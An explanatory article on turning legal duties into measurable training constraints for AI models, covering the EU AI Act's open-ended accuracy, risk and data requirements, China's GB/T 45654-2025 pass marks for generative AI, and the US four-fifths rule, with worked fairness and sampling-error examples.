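# Translating regulatory obligations into quantitative constraints on model training

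## From a legal duty to a number a model can be trained against

Translating regulatory obligations into quantitative constraints on model training means turning a legal duty into a quantity that developers can compute for a model, and a limit that the quantity must respect. Laws on artificial intelligence require systems to be accurate enough, avoid discrimination, be transparent and keep risks acceptable. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Because a model can't be trained against the word "appropriate", someone first has to decide what to measure, on whose data, and what result is good enough.

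For example, an employer might use a model to decide which of 100 female and 100 male applicants to interview. If the model selects 30 of the women and 40 of the men, the selection rates are 30 and 40 percent, and their ratio is 30/40 = 0.75. Whether the employer has broken the law, and what an engineer should change if so, depends on a series of decisions that the ratio does not settle.

### Training, metrics and thresholds

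A model of this kind is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, the developer collects past cases with known answers, such as former applicants and how they turned out in the job, and picks a loss function ℓ(ŷ, y), which measures how bad it is to predict ŷ when the truth is y. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss on the past cases. That average stands in for the expected loss over the whole population, E[ℓ(Ŷ, Y)], which *Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, calls "risk". No term in this expression represents the law, so a model that minimises it can have a ratio of selection rates of 0.4, 0.75 or 1.

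Many models produce a score, such as the estimated probability that a job applicant will do well, and a cut-off turns scores into decisions. The best cut-off is one half if hiring someone who does badly is as bad as rejecting someone who would have done well, and higher if the bad hire is worse.

A metric is a quantity that one computes from a model's outputs on data, for example accuracy (the share of correct predictions) or the ratio of selection rates. A threshold is the value that the metric must reach or must not exceed. A constraint makes the two binding. In humancompatible-train's *Constrained Optimization Overview*, a tutorial for a software library, the general form is:

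minimise E[f(x, ξ)] subject to E[g(x, ξ)] ≤ 0

Here x stands for the parameters, ξ for the data, f for the loss and g for the quantity that has to stay within its limit. The first half is ordinary training, and anything the law adds has to be expressed through g.

Models can memorise the cases they trained on, so developers hold back part of the data as a test set and measure performance on it. The result is still an estimate, because another sample from the same population would give a somewhat different figure. If the hiring screen judges 150 of 200 test applicants correctly, its estimated accuracy is 75 percent. A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in that estimate. At the usual 95 percent level, the interval here runs from about 69 to 81 percent. If the test were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. With a threshold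 of 70 percent, the interval includes values that would fail even though the estimate passes.

### Duties to reach an outcome, to follow a process, to disclose

Legal duties can require a system to achieve a result, an organisation to follow a process, or an organisation to document and disclose information. The AI Act mixes all of these, sometimes within one article. The European Commission's *Article 15* page opens with an outcome duty, to achieve appropriate accuracy. Two paragraphs later, it adds a disclosure duty, to declare the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out a process duty, to establish and maintain a risk management system. For high-risk uses such as hiring, the accuracy article applies from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

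A legal duty maps directly onto a training constraint only if it requires an outcome, because a constraint restricts what the model does. No choice of model parameters can satisfy a duty to establish a risk management system. A duty to declare a model's accuracy does not set a minimum level, so a provider whose model is right 60 percent of the time complies by reporting that figure.

Only a minority of the duties in the Act are of the kind that could become constraints. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements. Four raters put 40 of them under process, 20 under documentation and 27 under risks specific to AI. Those 27 match outcome duties only loosely, since eight concern human oversight, such as giving staff a way to stop the system, and eleven concern data. Six of the 27 come from Article 15.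 The raters were all AI engineers and researchers at one institution, and they agreed least about the risk category, so the proportion is uncertain.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) lists methods for checking each of the Act's main requirements. It separates controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, from tests, which examine measured behaviour. All seven methods for human oversight are controls. Five of the seven methods for robustness and safety are tests, as are two of the five for fairness. In one of those two fairness tests, the assessor verifies that the developer applies fairness metrics across protected groups, but the test doesn't specify which metric or what value.

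A process duty can still require a number indirectly. Article 9 requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so a provider must set its own threshold.

### Three definitions of equal treatment

Non-discrimination has the best-developed set of candidate metrics, and *Classification* reduces the dozens in the literature to three families. Ŷ = 1 means that the model selects an applicant, Y = 1 means that the applicant would do the job well, and A is the applicant's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of applicants in group a that the model selects.

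Equal selection rates, which the textbook calls independence and others call demographic parity, require

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

for any two groups a and b. Exact equality is rarely practical, so users allow some slack ε, either on the difference between the rates or on their ratio, which must then be at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2 the ratio form resembles the four-fifths rule of US employment practice, which the hiring screen fails at 0.75. The metric needs no information about who would do well. That is convenient, and it is also the main objection to it: an employer who selects carefully among men and carelessly among women, at the same rate, passes.

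Equal error rates, or separation, compare like with like:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

Equalized odds requires that applicants who would do well have the same chance of selection in both groups, and that applicants who would not do well also have the same chance in both groups. Critics object that when the share of able applicants differs between groups, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so forcing them to match makes predictions worse for someone. Defenders respond that the metric shows who is harmed by the model's mistakes.

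Equal precision asks whether selection means the same thing in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

The full criterion, sufficiency, also requires the same match among the rejected. For a model that outputs a score R, the corresponding property is calibration within groups, P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r. For example, 70 percent of the women with a score of 0.7 do well, and so do 70 percent of the men with that score. Ordinary training often comes close to this if the model can distinguish the groups. But calibrated scores do not guarantee equal precision above a cut-off, because the selected members of one group may have higher scores on average.

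Suppose that 40 of the 100 women and 60 of the 100 men in the hiring example would do the job well, and that the screen selects applicants as follows.

| Share | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, of all applicants | 30 of 100 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Selected, of those who would do well | 24 of 40 (60%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Selected, of those who would not | 6 of 60 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
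| Would do well, of those selected | 24 of 30 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |

Every row describes the same decisions. The screen selects women at a lower rate than men, but its error rates are equal for both groups. A rejected man could argue from the precision figures that the screen set a lower bar for women.

### The chain of translation

Applying a statute to model training requires separate judgements about the legal duty, the property of the model it concerns, the metric for that property, the data used to compute the metric, the threshold, the training constraint, and the evidence of compliance.

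**From duty to property.** US disparate impact law forbids neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group without sufficient justification. "Disadvantage" might mean fewer interviews per applicant or fewer per qualified applicant, and a lawyer has to say which. None of the formulas above includes justification, so that part of the duty is lost unless someone keeps track of it. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that their breakdown of the AI Act is one workable reading among several. Some duties may not translate into a measurable property. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of risk implies a quantity, while the concepts it rests on may be qualitative.

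**From property to metric.** An employer can't directly observe whether an applicant "would do the job well", so it might use supervisors' ratings, or whether the person stayed two years. Both are imperfect measures, for different reasons. Social scientists call the fit between a concept and its measure construct validity, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied this framework to fairness metrics. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises its criteria, which include whether the measure covers all relevant aspects of the concept and whether it predicts what it should. Supervisors' ratings that are prejudiced against women would fail, and a screen with equal error rates measured against those ratings would reproduce the prejudice.

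Even plain accuracy involves this kind of choice. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin-cancer app advertised as 99.8 percent accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors. A developer can weight them differently, but must then decide how much worse a patient's death is than a wasted appointment.

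**From metric to data.** The 0.75 figure was calculated from these 200 applicants and may differ for next year's. The employer knows how people performed only if it hired them, so error rates computed from personnel files leave out everyone it turned away. A test set also has to contain enough people from each relevant group. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that balancing a sample on sex, ethnicity, age and medical outcome at once takes a very large dataset. Developers who balance each characteristic separately may get poor estimates for combinations such as Black women. Their choice of which characteristics to balance therefore affects which groups' error rates they can see.

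Statistical tests can estimate how likely a ratio of 0.75 is to have arisen by chance, but not whether 0.75 is tolerable. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certification scheme that keeps these two questions separate. A public authority first sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions it covers, and engineers then check whether the system stays below it. The scheme is modelled on aviation, where the limit for a safety-critical function such as flight control is one failure in a billion hours. The acceptable probability of failure also depends on the system's role. A melanoma detector that replaces dermatologists' check-ups arguably has to outperform the dermatologists, while one that supports general practitioners might not need to perform as well.

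**From threshold to constraint.** With a threshold of 0.8, the hiring constraint in standard form is

0.8 × (men's selection rate) − (women's selection rate) ≤ 0

The screen gives 0.8 × 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.02, which is a violation. If the men's rate stays the same, selecting two more women would remove it. The developer still has to decide whether the requirement is binding or whether a violation is acceptable in exchange for a lower loss. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a genuine requirement should be a constraint, because a penalty with a fixed weight allows it to be traded against performance. A constraint's threshold is also in the units of the metric, so an outside auditor can understand and check it, but can't tell from a penalty weight of 3.7 what level of the metric is required.

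The developer must also specify which people the constraint averages over. Suppose the employer has two offices, each with 50 female and 50 male applicants. One selects 6 women and 20 men, and the other selects 26 women and 20 men. The combined ratio is 32/40 = 0.8, which passes, but the ratio in the first office is 0.3. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) describes a more severe case with several constraints, where each holds on average but no region of the data satisfies them all.

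Finally, someone has to show that the model meets the limit, and decide whether the estimate itself or the unfavourable end of its confidence interval must meet it. With 100 applicants per group, this choice matters because the ten-point gap might not be statistically significant. Some of the evidence will remain a matter of argument. The compliance checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* lists whether accuracy thresholds suit the intended use as a question that needs contextual assessment, not as a yes-or-no item.

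### Where the number acts

A developer who has a metric and a threshold can apply them at four points. The first is the training data, where the developer can add records of successful women or give existing ones more weight. Deleting the column that records sex does little, because many other features correlate weakly with sex and together reveal it. The second is the training objective, where the developer can add the constraint or a penalty to the optimisation. The third is after training, when the developer can adjust the outputs, for instance by lowering the cut-off for women until 32 pass, which makes the cut-off explicitly different for each group. The last is a test before release, which leaves the model unchanged and is used only to decide whether it may go into use.

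Legal provisions that sound like rules for training mostly take effect at this last point. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "designed and developed in such a way that they achieve" appropriate accuracy, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues place the duty's main effect at the evaluation stage, when the provider measures a finished model and decides whether to deploy it. Article 9 allows testing throughout development and requires it before the system reaches the market. The data rules in Article 10 are an exception, since they require the training data themselves to be relevant and sufficiently representative.

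Neither the accuracy duty nor the testing duty requires anyone to add a constraint to the loss. An employer's supplier could train twenty hiring screens normally, measure each one and release one with a ratio above 0.8. It would need a fresh test set to confirm the result, because the best score out of twenty is partly due to chance.

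## What the EU AI Act requires and where it gives no number

Five provisions of the AI Act determine most of what the supplier of a hiring screen has to measure. Four are articles on high-risk systems, and the fifth is Annex IV, which lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. None of them sets a numerical threshold.

| Provision | Kind of duty | What the provider has to quantify | Limit in the text |
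|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Process, with an outcome attached | Probability and severity of each harm; test results against the provider's own thresholds | Residual risk "judged to be acceptable" |
| Article 10, data | Process for handling data; outcome for the data sets | How closely the data match the people the system will judge | "Sufficiently representative" |
| Article 13, transparency | Disclosure to deployers | Expected accuracy; performance for particular groups "when appropriate" | None |
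| Article 15, accuracy and robustness | Outcome, plus disclosure | Accuracy; resilience to errors and attacks | "Appropriate"; "as resilient as possible" |
| Annex IV, documentation | Disclosure to authorities | Accuracy overall and for particular groups; possible discriminatory impacts | None |

### Acceptable risk

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A hiring screen can cause harm by rejecting people who would have done the job well. The screen in the earlier example rejects 16 of the 40 able women and 24 of the 60 able men, so an able applicant has a 40 percent chance of being rejected. Severity is harder to quantify, because a rejection might cost one person nothing and another a year's income.

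Article 9 requires the supplier to reduce such risks by design "in as far as technically feasible", to add safeguards against those it can't eliminate, and to inform the employer. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the risk that remains, called the residual risk, must be judged acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The text does not specify who judges this or how to add up different harms. Most providers assess their own conformity with the Act, so the supplier usually makes the judgement first and an authority may question it later.

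*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written while the Act was still in negotiation, calls the Commission's draft version of this test unworkable. It argues for adding reasonableness and cost–benefit considerations, along with guidance from regulators. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* links "acceptable residual risk" to proportionality and to the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable"). In British safety law, ALARP lets an operator stop reducing a risk once the cost of going further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The words "technically feasible" don't fit that reading well, since they don't mention cost. Even if authorities accept it, someone still has to quantify the harm of rejecting an able applicant.

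The testing rule in Article 9 requires the supplier to define its metrics and thresholds beforehand, so the supplier cannot choose the pass mark after seeing the results. The article calls the thresholds "probabilistic" but does not define the word. It could mean a limit on a probability, such as an accuracy of at least 70 percent, or a limit that the system must meet with a stated level of confidence. The earlier screen, with an estimated accuracy of 75 percent and a confidence interval reaching down to 69 percent, would pass on the first reading and fail on the second.

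### Data and bias

*Article 10*, on the European Commission's site, requires training and testing data sets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also have appropriate statistical properties for the groups the provider intends the system to be used on. A provider can measure some of this. For example, if women make up 45 percent of applicants but 20 percent of the training records, the gap is 25 percentage points. The Act sets no tolerance for that gap, and closing it would not remove prejudice from the records.

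Other parts of the article prescribe a process. The supplier has to formulate its assumptions about what the data measure, which would include the assumption that supervisors' ratings are evidence of good work. It has to examine the data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take "appropriate measures" against any it finds. To look for bias by ethnicity, it needs data on ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the narrow permission to use such data into a new Article 4a.

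Article 10 does not specify a fairness metric. Its duties apply to the data, so a supplier could meet all of them and still release a screening tool with a selection-rate ratio of 0.75. Whether that ratio is lawful depends on discrimination law outside the Act.

### Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 comes closest to a constraint on the model itself, but it uses "accuracy" in a broader sense than is usual in machine learning. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), which requests technical standards for the Act, defines accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task its developers designed it for. The decision warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which it treats as one possible metric among several. For an app designed to find melanomas, the share of melanomas it catches may be better evidence of accuracy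 in the broader sense than the share of its answers that are correct.

The European Commission's *Recital 74* adds that the appropriate level depends on the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. In the standardisation request, the state of the art means capability that practitioners accept as good practice, which may lag behind the latest research. The threshold is therefore relative, so a hiring screen that is right 75 percent of the time might be appropriate today and inadequate once established products reach 85 percent.

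Robustness is less settled still. One common definition in machine learning is the probability that a model stays correct under every small change to its input:

R = P(f(X + δ) = Y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε)

Here f is the model, X the input, Y the right answer, δ a change to the input and ε the largest change considered. To turn this into a constraint, a developer has to decide what counts as a change, how large ε is, and what value R must reach, none of which Article 15 specifies. For a hiring screen, the changes might be a missing date, a reworded sentence, or hidden text that an applicant adds to raise the score.

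Its wording also resembles two different mathematical problems. In the European Commission's text of the article, the first paragraph requires an "appropriate level" of robustness, which resembles a constraint, R ≥ r, with r left open. The fourth paragraph requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which resembles maximising R. A developer can stop at r under a constraint, but maximisation has no such stopping point and can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. The fifth paragraph covers deliberate attacks, such as tampering with training data, and goes back to requiring solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances".

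### What the provider has to disclose

Article 15 requires accuracy figures in the instructions for use, and the European Commission's *Article 13* page lists further requirements. The supplier must also tell the employer what foreseeable circumstances could change those figures, and must report performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate". The article also contains a general duty to make the system's output interpretable.

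The documentation described on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page must cover more, but it is for authorities, not the employer. It must cover accuracy for specific groups as well as overall, and explain why the provider's performance metrics suit the system. It must also identify the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". This is the closest these provisions come to requiring a fairness metric, and the provider chooses the metric. In the hiring example, the provider can report no gap if it compares error rates between women and men, but must report a gap of ten percentage points if it compares selection rates.

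Annex IV also requires the provider to describe what the system "is designed to optimise for" and any trade-offs the provider made between the Act's requirements. A provider would have to disclose that it added a fairness penalty to the loss, or that it trained for predictive accuracy alone, in which case an authority could ask why.

### Why the law leaves numbers to standards

The AI Act's lack of figures is typical of EU product law. Since 1985, legislators have limited these laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission requests a standard, a European standards organisation drafts it, and the Commission assesses the result. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Providers who follow the standard are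 then presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

A number in a harmonised standard would work as a safe harbour. If a standard for hiring screens set a minimum accuracy of 80 percent, a supplier at 82 percent would be presumed to meet the Act's accuracy requirement, although it would remain responsible for complying with the Act. Because using the standard is voluntary, a supplier at 78 percent could still try to show by other means that its accuracy was appropriate. Annex IV would then require it to describe its alternative solution in detail.

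Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for drafting the AI Act's standards, and their joint committee on AI is called JTC 21. The Commission has requested standards in ten areas, with "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, but does not require those criteria to be numerical limits. Accuracy standards must require providers to select, declare, measure and validate their own metrics and levels. The standards must also establish metrics, measured against defined levels, for particular kinds of system, but only "where justified". For risk management and data, the Commission asks for complete coverage of Articles 9 and 10 and mentions no limit.

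### The state of the standards

The draft European standard that matters most for training is prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics and what to document, but to let providers, and eventually enforcement agencies, decide which results are acceptable. They note that standards bodies usually avoid hard normative questions, and international standards on software testing and model evaluation also focus on procedure. JTC 21 is preparing two technical reports on accuracy in computer vision and natural language tasks, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that these will settle which errors are acceptable in a particular use. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but the researchers could not establish whether anyone was developing them.

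Their forecast concerns an unfinished text. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed a first deadline for the standards in April 2025 and a second in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management systems, which covers how a provider organises its work. The rest were still in development, including the drafts on risk management (prEN 18228) and bias (prEN 18283). A provider therefore has no finished harmonised standard from which to take a minimum accuracy or a maximum gap between groups.

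Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk duties. It lists the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities among the reasons compliance had become more burdensome than legislators expected. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed uses such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the original dates, which still appear in older papers, as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively.

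The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the organisations' technical board responded to the delay in October 2025 by allowing drafts to be published directly after a positive vote at the public enquiry stage, without the usual formal vote. The board also asked JTC 21 to form small groups of already active experts to finish the texts.

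If a standard contains a threshold, the members of these groups will have chosen it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public can't see which organisations the experts belong to. In a letter to the campaign group, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that most participants come from industry and defended this as a feature of highly technical work. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said its staff are observers who advise on the law and review drafts but do not write them. It also said it may not interfere with technical content that meets the legal requirements.

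In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways for it to encourage the standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent. She publicised these suggestions two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

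### General-purpose models

For general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, the Act does contain a number about training. Article 51, which activeMind.legal reproduces, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that a computer performs. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need

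6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

which is just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens it would reach 1.2 × 10^25 and cross it.

The Act sets no maximum on training compute, so exceeding 10^25 floating-point operations is lawful. Doing so places the model in the "systemic risk" category, which brings additional duties, and the provider must notify the European Commission. Some developers may stay below the threshold to avoid the extra work. A provider can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose such a risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission uses the figure to capture the most advanced models, so it is a proxy for capability and does not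 measure how often a model causes harm.

The additional duties set no numerical limits. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. These are mainly process duties, and the article sets no level below which a risk counts as mitigated.

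Until a harmonised standard exists, providers of general-purpose AI models can demonstrate compliance by relying on a code of practice or by showing the Commission that they have adequate alternative means of complying. The Commission had not requested a standard for these models by October 2026. It points providers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

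Under the Code's safety and security chapter, each signatory sets its own limits. For a systemic risk such as help with making biological weapons, the developer defines tiers, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the current model has reached. The developer then explains how it uses the tiers, with a safety margin, to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method is sound. One developer might place a tier at the point where novices using the model complete a dangerous laboratory procedure twice as often as novices without it, and another might choose three times as often. An outsider could check each model against its own developer's limit, but passing would not show that the two models had met the same standard.

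### Whether the open wording is a defect

EU product law is meant to work even when standards are missing. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that essential requirements should be precise enough for providers and authorities to assess compliance from the text. They find this much harder with the Act's requirement of "appropriate" accuracy than with the rules on lifts or machinery. They warn that providers may fall back on superficial evaluations that rank models against one another and neglect the harm the models' errors cause in use. The 2026 postponement supports this criticism, because late standards would have mattered less if providers could easily derive the requirements from the Act.

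The main argument for omitting a number is that no single figure would suit exam marking, border control and medical devices, all of which the law covers. A minimum accuracy of 95 percent would be meaningless for an app that looks for a rare cancer, yet it might exclude a hiring screen that predicts performance better than any interviewer. The Commission concedes in its request that even standards can't always address each specific purpose. A statutory figure would also become outdated as the technology improves.

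The compute threshold weakens the argument that numbers in legislation become outdated, because the Act sets a number there and lets the Commission amend it without a new law. It doesn't weaken the argument that AI systems vary too much for a single number, because training computation is measured in the same unit for every model, whereas the harm an error causes depends on what the system is for.

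The Act has no general accuracy figure because the uses it covers vary so much. That reason doesn't apply to a standard for a single use, such as melanoma detection, and the Commission's request leaves room for such standards. The difficulty is agreeing on the figure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that there is no general scientific consensus on acceptable error rates or trade-offs across domains. Without that consensus, a committee drawn mostly from industry would decide how many missed cancers are acceptable.

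## Laws and standards that do state numbers

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets pass marks for AI models. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It limits how much objectionable material the training data may contain, how often the model may produce such material, and how often it may refuse to answer. Other numerical rules each cover a single field, such as hiring or life insurance in the United States or automated driving in the European Union.

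### China's limits on data and outputs

The Chinese standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image or promoting violence. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two, grossly inaccurate content and unhelpful content, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

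| What the provider measures | Minimum sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or unhealthy content in one data source | Not stated | At most 5% |
| Training data that people judge acceptable | 4,000 items | At least 96% |
| Training data that automated tools judge acceptable | 10% of the data | At least 98% |
| Outputs free of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
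| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |

The provider checks each data source, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or unhealthy, which mainly means that it contains one of the first 29 risks, the provider may not train on that source. The provider must also filter all the remaining data. A data set drawn entirely from sources at the 5 percent limit would be only 95 percent acceptable and would fail the manual check unless the filter removed about a fifth of the bad material.

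The automated check has the higher pass mark, but keyword lists and classification models miss unacceptable items that people recognise. If 4 percent of the items are unacceptable and the tools catch half of them, the same data will score 96 percent on the manual check and 98 percent on the automated check. A provider that has already filtered its data with those tools will score even higher on the automated check, because the filter has removed what they can detect.

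For the output test, the provider writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions, draws at least 1,000 at random and examines the model's answers, both manually and with automated tools. In the form used for the hiring constraint earlier, the requirement is

0.90 − P(output contains none of the 31 risks) ≤ 0

The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. A provider therefore can't meet the limit by placing a filter between the model and the user, and has to change the model itself. The standard requires providers to treat safety as a primary measure of output quality during training, and it suggests fine-tuning the model on safety examples. It doesn't require providers to include the 90 percent limit in the loss function, so the limit applies when the provider tests the model.

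Making a model more cautious helps it meet the first refusal limit but makes the second harder to meet. A model that refused every question would produce no harmful content and would pass the first refusal test, but it would fail the second. The questions a model must answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as topics such as gender and health, so a developer can't simply block all political questions.

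### What the samples can establish

Suppose that exactly 96 percent of a data set is acceptable and that reviewers check 4,000 items. The standard error of their estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.96 × 0.04 / 4,000) ≈ 0.0031

The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, or about 0.6 percentage points. If a data set is exactly at the limit, the sample will usually give a result between 95.4 and 96.6 percent, and the data set will pass about half the time. The check is reliable further from the limit. A data set that is 95 percent acceptable passes about once in 500 attempts, and one that is 97 percent acceptable fails less than once in a thousand.

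The output test is less precise, with a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points for 1,000 questions. A model whose true rate is 89 percent passes the manual check about one time in six. The test method does not limit how many samples a provider may draw, and such a model has about a 60 percent chance of passing at least once in five fresh samples. The refusal tests have a margin of error of 2.5 points, and a model that refuses 93 percent of the questions it should refuse passes about one time in ten.

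In each case the standard compares the estimate itself with the limit. If the standard instead required the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval to reach 90 percent, a provider testing 1,000 outputs would need to score about 92 percent.

The standard sets no minimum sample for a single data source, and this omission matters more. Suppose 8 percent of the items in a source are illegal or unhealthy. A provider that checks 100 of them has a nearly one in five chance of finding five or fewer bad items and accepting the source. The standard also doesn't define a data item. If every document in a collection has ten paragraphs, and 5 percent of the documents contain one bad paragraph each, the collection is 95 percent acceptable by document and 99.5 percent acceptable by paragraph.

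The choice of questions probably affects the output score more than sampling error does. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others, and it calls for monthly updates. It does not specify how hard the questions should be, so the provider decides how many blunt and how many disguised requests to include. A model might answer 95 percent of the blunt requests safely but only 70 percent of the disguised ones.

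The 90 percent limit also applies to all the risks together. If gender, age and health discrimination have 50 questions each in a bank of 2,000, a model could fail all 150 and still score around 92.5 percent, provided it made no other mistakes.

Another weakness is that the standard does not require providers to keep training questions out of the output test. It suggests, among other measures, optimising the model with a bank of risky questions and then testing it again. If those questions are also in the bank for the output test, a high score may only reflect memorised answers.

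### Legal status and enforcement

The same percentages appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document that TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued to support the government's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI. Providers were to assess their services against it and submit a report of the results when they filed a service with the authorities. If a provider did the assessment in-house, senior managers, including the company's legal representative, had to sign the report.

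A provider that missed a limit could still submit its report. TC260 allowed it to record that it did not conform, explain why, and either prove that another measure was equally effective or describe how it would comply later. The overall conclusion would then be that the service partially met the requirements.

The 2025 version ranks higher because it is a national standard, but it gives several of the numbers less weight. The 5 percent limit for sources and the 90 percent limit for outputs are in the main text. The 96 and 98 percent limits for training data and both refusal limits are now in an appendix marked "for reference", though a result that misses them still counts as non-compliant there. The 2024 document called for measures such as suspension against users who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day, but the new standard leaves the provider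 to set and announce that number.

A vendor's catalogue entry, *GB/T 45654-2025*, classes the standard as "recommended". The standard can still have practical force, because its introduction links it to the filing and registration of services and its scope clause describes it as a reference for the authorities. If officials judge filings by it, a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to comply.

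The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the standard, says in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) that it is unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid turnover of models in the Chinese industry. The standard calls for a new in-house safety assessment after every important update, so a company that updates its model every month would have to repeat its checks just as often.

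CSET's introduction to its translation of an earlier draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, described the main aim as preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and hate speech to criticism of its monopoly on power. The final list of risks keeps this mixture. An output that leaks someone's medical records and one that harms the national image each count as one failure, so the 90 percent figure measures political conformity as well as safety.

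### The four-fifths rule

Since 1978, US agencies have used the four-fifths rule to test hiring practices. They divide each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, and generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower rate of selection.

The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted, according to the law firm NT Lakis in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. A low ratio does not by itself make a practice unlawful. Under the Guidelines, an employer can defend such a practice by showing that it relates to the job and that the business needs it, as The National Law Review explains. The number therefore helps to identify practices that an employer has to justify. The Guidelines may not last, since the Justice Department's Office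 of Legal Counsel (2026) has concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law.

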